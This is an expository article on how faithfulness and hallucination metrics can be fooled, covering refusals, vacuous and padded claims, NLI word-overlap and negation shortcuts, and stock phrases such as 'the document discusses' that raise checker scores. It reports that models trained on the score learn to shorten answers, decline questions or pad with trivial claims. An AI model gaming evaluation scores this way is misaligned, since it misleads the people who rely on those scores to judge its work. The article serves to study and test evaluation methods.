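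A checker that looks at one response sentence at a time can miss even the 5% that are not entailed. When it checks the sentence "That's why a team from the Indian army plans to go up", it finds the identical sentence in the source. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes a likely reason NLI training doesn't prevent this. Most NLI datasets are built on the assumption that both texts are about the same thing, so annotators interpret the hypothesis in the context of the premise. A model trained on such data will tend to give "that" the meaning it has in the source, but the reader needs the meaning it has in the summary.

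Existing metrics did poorly in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The table shows each metric's correlation with the annotators' labels, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. DAE, like FactCC, uses entailment, QuestEval uses question answering, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words of the two texts. Zhang and colleagues designed ExtEval for extractive summaries.

| Metric | Incorrect coreference | All five types together |
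|---|---|---|
| FactCC | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| DAE | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| ExtEval | 0.17 | 0.54 |

ExtEval looks for the errors directly. It runs a coreference model on the source and the summary and checks whether the same word refers to different things in each. It also flags pronouns that appear before the person or thing they refer to, connecting words whose neighbouring sentence is missing, and large differences in sentiment between the summary and the source. The comparison favours ExtEval somewhat, because the researchers built it around the same five error types that their annotators labelled.

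It flagged 32 summaries for incorrect coreference, and 28 of them had the error, but it missed more than half of all such cases. The researchers wrote a simple program that tried to repair the 28 summaries by replacing the misleading word with the name or phrase the source first used for the same thing. This corrected 16 of them. The repaired sentences are no longer exact copies of the source, but they are closer to its meaning.

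## Short and empty answers that also score well

A system can also raise its faithfulness score by saying less. The score is a precision, so it depends only on the claims a response makes, and leaving out the least certain ones usually helps. Suppose a system could make ten claims about a source, five with a 99% chance of passing a perfect checker and five with an 80% chance. Making only the five safest claims raises the expected score from 0.895 to 0.99, but on average it omits four correct facts to avoid one error.

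That can be a good trade if the facts are drug doses. But the score rises even when the trade is bad, and models trained on the score learn to shorten their answers or decline questions.

### Leaving things out

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a benchmark of long answers about documents. The benchmark's judges accept a response only if the document supports every claim in it. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this, but the response gives no reason for the fall.

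To prevent short, empty answers from scoring well, the benchmark's judges also decide whether each response sufficiently addresses the request, and the benchmark counts those that don't as inaccurate. This penalizes the emptiest answers, but the test is yes-or-no, so a response that gives three of six reasons could pass and then score the same as one that gives all six.

Large differences in content can also go unnoticed between ordinary models. On the ASQA questions, Pham and colleagues measured two models before any training on the score:

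| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 24 |
| Expected short answers included | 45.5% | 35.2% |

The faithfulness scores are almost equal, although Llama's answers are a third as long and include fewer of the expected answers.

### Refusing to answer

A refusal makes no claim about the subject of the question, so it is unclear what score it should get. A source rarely strictly entails a sentence like "The passages do not say who designed the bridge", because texts seldom list what they leave out. In practice, different metrics score refusals differently.

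*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, found that RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B seems to count such refusals as supported. One model in the experiments by Pham and colleagues declined 64.5% of the ASQA questions and still scored 92.0%, which is possible only if the checker accepted most of the refusals.

How an evaluation scores refusals can change a system's overall score a lot. Suppose a system declines 40 of 100 questions and averages 0.90 on the other 60. Its overall score is 0.94 if refusals count as 1, 0.90 if the evaluation leaves them out, and 0.54 if they count as 0.

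None of these three rules is right for every refusal, because declining is correct when the passages don't contain the answer. Pham and colleagues used a language model to review 575 refusals by models that had not been trained on the score, and it classified 85.4% of them as cases where the passages did not answer the question.

*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of conversations with a search assistant, therefore scores refusals separately:

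| | The system answers | The system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The passages contain at least part of the answer | usual score | 0 |
| The passages do not contain the answer | 0 | 1 |

A single refusal rate can't distinguish a cautious system from one that declines the right questions. *RefusalBench* (2025) reports two rates: the *false refusal rate*, which is the share of answerable questions that a system declines, and the *missed refusal rate*, which is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers. Measuring them requires a label for whether each question is answerable and a way to detect refusals. The benchmark's detector is more than 97% accurate.

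### Restating the question

A system asked when the Golden Gate Bridge opened could respond, "The Golden Gate Bridge opened." The source entails this sentence, so even a perfect checker would pass it, although it only repeats what the user already knew.

Pham and colleagues call such a sentence *vacuous* and detect it by running the checker a second time, with the question in place of the passages. If the checker still accepts the sentence, the sentence needed no evidence from the source. Their example is "The song was released", in response to a question about a song.

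They report the vacuous share among the sentences that a model wrote itself and the checker accepted. These are the figures for Qwen3.5-9B before training on the score:

| Questions | Words per answer | Refusal rate | Vacuous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 119 | 2.7% | 16.6% |
| ClapNQ | 83 | 4.3% | 21.2% |
| ASQA | 73 | 6.1% | 22.5% |
| ELI5 | 102 | 4.3% | 38.6% |
| ExpertQA | 110 | 7.3% | 40.5% |

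On ELI5, the model gives fairly long answers and rarely refuses, so neither length nor refusal rate would reveal the vacuous sentences. The checker accepted about 76% of the model's authored sentences. If 38.6% of those were vacuous, only about 47% of its authored sentences were both supported and informative. Some of the vacuous sentences may be partial refusals, because the test can also flag statements that the passages don't contain an answer.

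The test misses empty sentences that go slightly beyond the question. For example, "The bridge has an interesting history" doesn't follow from a question about the opening date, so the test doesn't flag it, even though it contains almost no information.

### Repeating trivially true claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study metrics that check a text claim by claim. They point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Their experiments measure factuality, but a faithfulness score has the same weakness if the source supports the repeated claim.

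Padding can also arise without any attempt to cheat. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that an earlier metric extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". The metric also turned a description of Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, the first being that the house is a place.

CORE filters the claims before the metric checks them. It gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is. The user or a language model lists statements that are true of almost any subject in the domain, such as "this person exists" for biographies. An NLI model trained to output probabilities then estimates how likely each claim is given those statements. The weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a claim with probability 0.95 has weight 0.05, and one with probability 0.05 has weight 3.0. CORE drops claims that follow directly from the listed statements.

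It then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, allowing no claim in the set to entail another. It also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the response, because claim extraction can introduce errors.

For example, a response about the astronaut Michael Collins might produce these four claims, the first of which has the wrong year:

- Collins was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1968.
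- Collins was the command module pilot for Apollo 11.
- Collins was a command module pilot.
- Collins was a pilot.

Without the filter, three of the four claims are correct and the score is 0.75. Each claim entails the ones below it, so CORE keeps only the first and most informative claim, which is wrong, and the score is 0. The filter stops repetition from raising the score, but it can also give a 0 to a sentence with only one wrong detail.

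To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained two models to write biographies full of trivial or repeated statements. One was Mistral-7B, and the other was GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. They scored the results with FActScore, a metric that checks claims against Wikipedia:

| Biographies | Without CORE | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
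| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones without the filter, but close to zero with it. GPT-2 gained much less from repetition, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before repeating it can help.

In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then padded them with trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on the unfiltered metric, but never on the filtered one.

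The filter also lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary medical answers, from 83.4% to 71.3%, so filtered and unfiltered scores are not comparable. Jiang and colleagues note that CORE depends on the accuracy of its NLI models and may not stop every kind of manipulation. CORE also doesn't penalize omission, because a response with only one claim still scores 1 if that claim is informative and correct.

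### Fact recall and F1

Detecting omissions requires a second measure, fact recall: the share of the relevant facts in the source that the response states.

The *F1 score* combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Suppose a source contains ten relevant facts. The table compares five possible responses, assuming a perfect checker:

| Response | Claims | Supported | Relevant facts stated | Precision | Fact recall | F1 |
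|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| One fact in ten wordings | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Nine facts and one error | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All ten facts and five errors | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The whole source, copied | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The response with a single safe fact scores higher on precision than the one with nine facts and one error, but lower on F1. Averaging the single-fact response's precision and recall would give 0.55, but F1 uses the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values. A refusal states no facts, so its recall is 0, and its F1 is 0 by convention.

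Copying the whole source still gets a perfect F1 score, as the last row shows, because precision and recall are both perfect even if two thirds of the copied claims are irrelevant.

F1 also gives equal weight to errors and omissions, which may not suit the task. The response with five errors scores 0.80, but few people would want to rely on it. Reporting precision and recall separately lets readers decide which matters more.

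### When nobody can list the relevant facts

For a fixed set of questions, people can decide in advance which facts are relevant. For *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), annotators listed the essential facts for about 1,500 questions about images. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. Of 15 models, GPT-5 mini avoided contradictions most often, in 65.1% of its responses, but ranked fifth for accuracy because it left out essential facts more often than the leaders.

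Checking an answer against a list of the facts it should include doesn't work for a system that keeps getting new questions. A request to describe the history of a city, for example, has no definite list of relevant facts, and reasonable people would choose different ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a complete list infeasible for open-domain text.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced a workaround called *F1@K*, which replaces the list with a target number of facts, K. If S is the number of supported claims in the response,

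recall up to K = the smaller of S ÷ K and 1,

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of this value and precision. With K = 10, a response with nine supported claims and one error has a recall of 0.9 and an F1@K of 0.9, as in the table. Further supported claims after the tenth don't increase recall.

F1@K penalizes very short answers, but it doesn't check which facts an answer contains. The response that repeats one fact in ten wordings has ten supported claims, so its F1@10 is 1.00, although its true F1 is 0.18. Preventing this would require a filter like CORE.

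The choice of K is also a problem. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in all the models' responses to a type of question. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Both targets depend on the models being tested. If the models all wrote shorter answers and the median fell from 20 to 10, the recall of an unchanged response with 10 supported claims would rise from 0.5 to 1. Using one K for a whole group of questions also sets the same target for a minor local official as for a president.

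In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) criticise such targets as brittle and instead build a list of facts automatically. They retrieve documents for each question, have a language model extract facts, and remove duplicates. They then prompt a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the response covers, divided by the total weight of all the facts.

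The quality of this list depends on what the search finds. The lists for biographies averaged only 11.4 facts. No model's biographies had a precision above 14.1% or a recall above 10.9%. Mistral-7B's precision was 9.9%, while an earlier version scored 54.0% on biographies in the CORE experiments. The two experiments covered different people and used different methods, but a gap this large suggests that the retrieved evidence left out many true facts.

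Jafari and colleagues conclude that models generally do better on precision than on recall, but in one of their three groups of questions, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. *LongRecall* (2025) proposes another way to measure recall, but still describes completeness in fully open-ended text as an unsolved challenge.

### A test with a known list of facts

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids the problem by choosing a subject with complete records, Formula 1 motor racing. Fixed rules turn timing data into a list of checkable facts about each strategic decision. One such decision is the *undercut*, in which a driver changes tyres before a rival to get ahead. The facts for an undercut are the laps on which the two drivers stopped, the move and its outcome, and the time gained.

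Six general language models received the data and explained the decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and rules compared them with the records. The study therefore doesn't test an NLI checker, but its precision is the same kind of score. The table gives the results for a sample of 207 decisions:

| Model | Precision (Portuguese) | Recall (Portuguese) | F1 (Portuguese) | Precision (English) | Recall (English) | F1 (English) |
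|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

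In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but stated only 46% of the relevant facts and ranked last by F1. Santillana presents this as the main result, but Grok's precision was only 0.001 higher than GPT-5.5's, and five of the six models had similar F1 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a clearer example, with the lowest precision in Portuguese but by far the highest F1, because it stated 84% of the facts.

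In English, Grok ranked first by F1 among the models that Santillana had not fine-tuned for the task. High precision therefore doesn't always come with low recall, even for the same model. The English figures for Grok and DeepSeek are less comparable with the others because a content filter blocked 71 of the 207 inputs for both.

The pattern also appeared in a weather forecast test, where each record lists the temperature, wind, sky conditions and chance of rain. In English, DeepSeek had the lowest precision of five models, 0.86, but the highest F1, because it covered 85% of the facts while the others covered about half.

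No human judged the metric. Its scores on 120 explanations had a correlation of 0.55 with those of a separate language model. The rules also check only certain types of fact, so they miss other invented details. One explanation said Verstappen was a driver's teammate and mentioned a title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the explanation received a perfect precision score.

Santillana also tested whether the models left facts out only because the original prompt hadn't asked for them. In English, five of the models got a new prompt asking for every fact the data supported. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Santillana concludes that the prompt did not cause the low recall.

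Almost all of this drop came from Grok, whose recall fell from 0.84 to 0.27. The mean for the other four models fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. It is strange that a request for more facts would lower recall so much, and a scoring fault could explain it. Santillana warns that when the software calls a language model too often, failed claim extractions can silently count as zero, and that this temporarily reversed one ranking in the study. Such a fault would lower recall but not precision, and Grok's precision stayed at 0.88.

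## Surface features that checkers mistake for support

Copied sentences, short answers and empty statements would score well even with a perfect checker, because the source supports them. Real checkers also make mistakes, many caused by surface features of the text. A checker may accept a false sentence because it shares many words with the source, or reject a correct one because it contains "not". Two equally faithful systems can therefore get different scores because their styles differ.

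### Word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models had learned shortcuts from their training data. They described three:

| Shortcut | The model assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | anything made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
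| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it. They often work, which is why a model might learn them.

The researchers built HANS, a dataset of 30,000 sentence pairs, to test whether models relied on these shortcuts. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right on the first half. On the second half, where guessing would score 50%, they mostly scored below 10%. The strongest model, BERT, scored 0% when the subject and object swapped places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set, so a good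 result on an ordinary benchmark doesn't rule out reliance on these shortcuts.

HANS was also fairly hard for crowd workers, who were right 76% of the time, compared with 97% for linguists. But the crowd workers did about equally well on the entailed and non-entailed examples, so they were not using the same shortcuts as the models.

The training data explains much of the models' behaviour. In MultiNLI, 2,158 pairs fit the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these 133 right with another shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. The improvement did not always extend to sentence types missing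 from the added examples.

These shortcuts raise the faithfulness scores of responses that reuse the source's words but change their meaning. For example, a checker that relies on the constituent shortcut would accept "the bridge would collapse in an earthquake" even if the clause appears in the source only as a prediction that the writer rejects.

Small models still learn the lexical overlap shortcut from ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. A method that finds shortcuts and discourages the model from using them raised the HANS score to 54.3%, barely better than guessing, and the result varied widely between training runs. Some checkers, such as the open version of HHEM, are about as small as BERT-base. They were trained on different data and may not have learned the shortcut, but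 the BERT-base result is a reason to test them for it.

Larger language models show a milder pattern. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their accuracy on inference tasks tended to be lower when the premise and hypothesis shared less wording. The datasets compared also differed in sentence length, so this does not prove that overlap was the cause.

### How overlap distorts rankings

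A checker that relies on overlap gives extractive systems more credit than their accuracy deserves. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* tested two entailment-based metrics, FactCC and DAE, against human ratings of news summaries by 16 systems. Both metrics followed density more closely than they followed the human ratings:

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
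|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Even a perfect metric would correlate somewhat with density, because copied text is more often faithful. But density's correlation with the human ratings was only roughly 0.4, about the same as DAE's. DAE's scores correlated almost twice as strongly with density as the human ratings did.

The researchers then tested how often each metric put two systems in the same order as the human ratings did. They repeated this for a subset of systems that they called abstractive and faithful, with human ratings above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. (A density of just under 30 still means a lot of copying, so "abstractive" is relative here.)

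| Method | All pairs of systems | Abstractive, faithful systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| New metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Across all pairs, ranking systems by how much they copied worked as well as either metric. Within the subset, both metrics were less than 50% accurate, worse than random guessing. Systems in the subset had similar human ratings, so some of the "correct" orderings may be wrong, but random errors of this kind would pull a metric's accuracy towards 50%, not below it. But the subset is small, so chance may also have contributed.

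The new metric in the last row uses adversarial training. One part of the model predicts whether a summary is faithful, and another predicts its density from the same internal representation. Training pushes that representation to help predict faithfulness but not density. This lowered the metric's correlation with density to 0.28. A version of the model without the density predictor got only 27.7% of the pairs in the subset right, so the improvement came from the adversarial training rather than the choice of model. Even so, the metric's accuracy of 59.2% is too low to rely on when choosing between two good systems.

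### Corrections and harmless edits

FactCC and DAE are old. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied six metrics, most of them newer:

- QuestEval, which generates and answers questions
- SummaC-Conv, which uses an NLI model
- UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which use models trained specially for evaluation
- ChatGPT-DA, which prompts GPT-4o-mini to rate a summary's consistency with its source

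They first trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone. These included shared word pairs, shared names, the share of new words, similarity in meaning as measured by BERT, and how much shorter the summary was than the source. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier labelled it correctly with confidence, hard if it labelled it incorrectly with confidence, and medium otherwise.

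All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv already dropped sharply on the medium ones. This fits the idea that the metrics rely on surface features, but labelling errors could also contribute to the drop. If an annotator wrongly marked a near-copy as unfaithful, the classifier would confidently predict that it was faithful, and the summary would count as hard. A metric that correctly rated it as faithful would then be penalised.

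A second experiment provides more direct evidence. It used summaries that contained errors and versions that people had corrected with minimal edits. A GPT-4 model also rewrote the summaries in ways that should not affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing, simplifying or reordering them. A good metric should score the corrected version higher than the original and the harmless rewrite about the same as the original.

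Only ChatGPT-DA's scores changed consistently in response to the corrections. QuestEval's and SummaC-Conv's scores hardly changed, and some metrics' scores changed more after harmless edits than after corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences reworded with a negation. In one example, the summary said someone had the wrong day for a test, and the rewrite said they did not realise the test was not on the day they thought.

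Most of the metrics also gave a faulty summary a higher score after the researchers added an irrelevant sentence from the source. The gain was often at least as large as the gain from correcting the error. If a metric averages over sentences, its score should rise, because the source supports the added sentence. The rise is a checker error only if the metric gives a single verdict on the whole summary, because the original error is still there.

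### Stock phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for text that raises scores without containing any facts. For each metric, they identified word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries. These included "the document" and "document discusses", so they tested the unfinished sentence "the document discusses". They also tested a full sentence claiming that the summary agrees with the document.

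On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which score from 0 to 1, these phrases *alone* scored on average over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the errors did, and often more than the difference between summaries by GPT-4 or Gemini and those by much weaker models. ChatGPT-DA's scores barely changed.

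The researchers also give some examples, which they picked for their large effects. The last column, which is not from the paper, is the average of the scores for the summary and the phrase.

| Metric | Subject of the summary | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Both together | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | People in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | A text encoding method | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
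| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4's UK release | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | Water having a "memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is the average of the two parts' scores. The phrase's own very high score raised that average without making the false claim about water look any more plausible. Scoring each sentence separately and removing those that contain no claim about the subject would prevent this. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the combined score is higher than the average, so averaging doesn't fully explain it.

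With a pass mark of 0.5, the phrase would turn a fail into a pass in the first three examples, where it is a full sentence claiming agreement with the document. That claim is false if the summary is wrong, yet the metrics gave it between 0.93 and 0.99. A system can benefit without cheating, since many models naturally write phrases like "the document discusses".

### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

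Stock phrases mislead prompted language models less, but these models may judge a statement against facts learned in training instead of against the source. If the source contains a misprinted date, for example, a model might reject a response that repeats it and accept one that gives the real date.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini as a faithfulness judge on Wikipedia articles and on versions altered to support a false claim. Each article came with two summaries, one that it supported and one that it didn't. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases with the original articles, but in about 3% with the altered ones, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world. The average gap between its scores for the two summaries was also narrower with the altered articles.

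Three per cent is a small share, but the effect can be much larger in other settings. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Half of the candidates matched the reference and half did not, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer from the same dataset.

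| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The most common failure was to reject a candidate that matched the replacement reference. Judges made few errors when the replacement agreed with their prior beliefs, so they could do the task. The effect was stronger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, perhaps because models are less confident about the latter.

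Random replacements can be absurd, and GPT-4o did better when the replacements were plausible wrong answers, at 77.1%. A bare reference answer is also less persuasive than a whole article that supports the false claim, which may be why GPT-4o-mini did much better in the Wikipedia experiment. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering and caution that summaries may be different.

Changing the prompt helped only a little. An explicit instruction to follow the reference narrowed GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step widened the drop to 66.2. Choosing a different model helped far more. The researchers conclude that the weakness persists as models get larger. This is true of some of the models they compared, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Developers who use a cheaper judge should check for this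 problem, particularly if their sources contain fiction, disputed claims or recent corrections to well-known facts.

### Supported text that checkers reject

Errors in the other direction lower the scores of systems that write in their own words. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 711 summaries of long documents in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning. The documents were science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and sets of computer science papers, averaging between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens.

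These are the average scores for the legal summaries:

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
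| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Paraphrasing, simplifying and shortening hardly affected the average score of MiniCheck (the 7-billion-parameter version from Bespoke Labs). Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.38 and SummaC-Conv from 0.33 to 0.21. A system that paraphrased legal texts would therefore lose about a third of its score on these two metrics without making any more errors. Simplifying raised SummaC-ZS from 0.38 to 0.47, so a system that writes short, plain sentences would have an advantage on that metric.

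Averages can also hide changes in individual summaries, because increases and decreases cancel out. The researchers therefore averaged the size of the changes, ignoring their direction. This average was largest for the legal summaries and smallest for the computer science ones, where several papers often repeat the same information.

### Negation

Negation appears to have by far the largest effect, cutting MiniCheck's score on the legal summaries from 0.84 to 0.40, but many of the negated summaries had probably changed in meaning. When Mujahid and colleagues used an NLI model to compare each rewritten sentence with the original summary, it found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, depending on the dataset, but in no more than about 5% of the sentences for any other type of edit.

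The researchers argue that contradictions in single sentences are to be expected, since a summary can keep its overall meaning even if individual sentences are negated, but their example does not support this. The original says that some neural networks learn from observations of fluids, usually from large datasets. The rewrite says that they do not learn from observations, usually from small datasets. A good checker should reject that sentence, so much of MiniCheck's drop may be correct.

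If so, the metrics whose scores barely changed are the flawed ones. On the science fiction summaries, AlignScore rose from 0.18 to 0.20 after negation, and SummaC-Conv fell only from 0.23 to 0.22. Both scored the originals so low that there was little room to fall, but this also means they could hardly distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

A more careful experiment suggests that negation does cause errors. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) added a single "not" to each statement, which made true ones false and false ones true. They filtered the results with GPT-4o and checked all 1,950 remaining examples by hand. Llama-3-8B's accuracy at detecting hallucinations fell from 66.0% to 51.8% in summaries, close to guessing, and from 78.3% to 45.0% in dialogue.

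The small models in this study tended to label negated statements as hallucinated, whether or not they were. This resembles the shortcut that MultiNLI encourages, which is to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. A system that writes "the bridge did not open until May 1937" might therefore score lower than one that writes "the bridge opened in May 1937". The study covers only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger judges may handle negation better.

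### Long sources

The amount of source text the checker receives can matter more than the wording of the response. For most of the metrics, Mujahid and colleagues checked each summary sentence against the most similar sentences in the document, and varied how many neighbouring sentences to include. On the legal summaries, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 with no neighbours to 0.64 with two on each side. MiniCheck's rose from 0.47 to 0.60, and reached 0.84 in the main experiment, where it received the full document.

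The summaries were identical in each case. With a narrow search, a checker rejects sentences because the evidence wasn't retrieved, so the measured hallucination rate mostly reflects the search settings. The two SummaC metrics gained little from more context.

In the legal and science fiction datasets, the metrics tended to give lower scores to broad sentences, which resembled many parts of the document, than to specific ones. One likely reason is that the evidence for a sentence like "The hero gradually loses faith in the mission" is spread over many pages. On the computer science papers, many of the metrics gave broad sentences higher scores, perhaps because each paper repeated the same general points. Nobody labelled these sentences for faithfulness, so some of the low scores may be right.

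### Clinical trial summaries

These problems can make a score almost meaningless in a specialised field. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small NLI model then compared every sentence of the 1,800 summaries with the full trial record.

The average entailment probability was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini. If a sentence needs a probability of at least 0.5 to pass, at most 32% of GPT-4o's sentences can pass (0.16 ÷ 0.5 = 0.32), and the rest would count as unsupported.

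A human annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The average was 2.29 for factual accuracy and 2.73 for the handling of statistics, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of over two thirds. The lowest average, 1.55, was for avoiding unsupported claims, but the annotator rated whole summaries, so one or two invented claims could lower a summary's rating.

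The entailment scores had a correlation of 0.30 with one human annotator's overall ratings of only 51 summaries (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). For unsupported claims, which entailment scores are meant to detect, the correlation was −0.06, or practically zero.

Williams explains this by arguing that entailment measures whether a sentence is consistent with the source, so a plausible invention can pass. But an NLI model should label such an invention neutral and give it a low entailment probability. More likely, the model couldn't do this task. Small NLI models learn mostly from pairs of short texts, but a trial record is long, technical and structured. If the model gives low scores to nearly everything, supported or not, the scores can't show which claims are invented.

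The study also tested whether giving the models related medical abstracts made their summaries more faithful. The average entailment probability rose by 0.0125, which is statistically significant with 1,800 pairs of summaries (p < 0.0001). But since the score did not track unsupported claims, the increase is not evidence that the summaries contained fewer of them. The summaries may have used wording that the NLI model scores higher.

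### A test with twenty responses

A user can look for these faults before relying on a score. The test takes an afternoon and needs no special data:

1. Pick twenty responses by the system that you want to evaluate. In each, find a sentence that the source clearly supports.
2. Make the edits in the table below to each sentence. A language model can draft them, but a person should read every one, since supposedly harmless edits can change the meaning.
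3. Score the original and edited sentences with the same checker, threshold and search settings as in the real evaluation.

The source text in the examples says that the Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in May 1937 and had the longest main span of any suspension bridge until 1964.

| Edit | Example | Correct result | A wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The Golden Gate Bridge began carrying traffic in May 1937. | Pass | Reliance on shared wording |
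| Harmless negation | The Golden Gate Bridge did not open to traffic until May 1937. | Pass | "Not" acting as a sign of error |
| New error | The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in May 1957. | Fail | Weak error detection |
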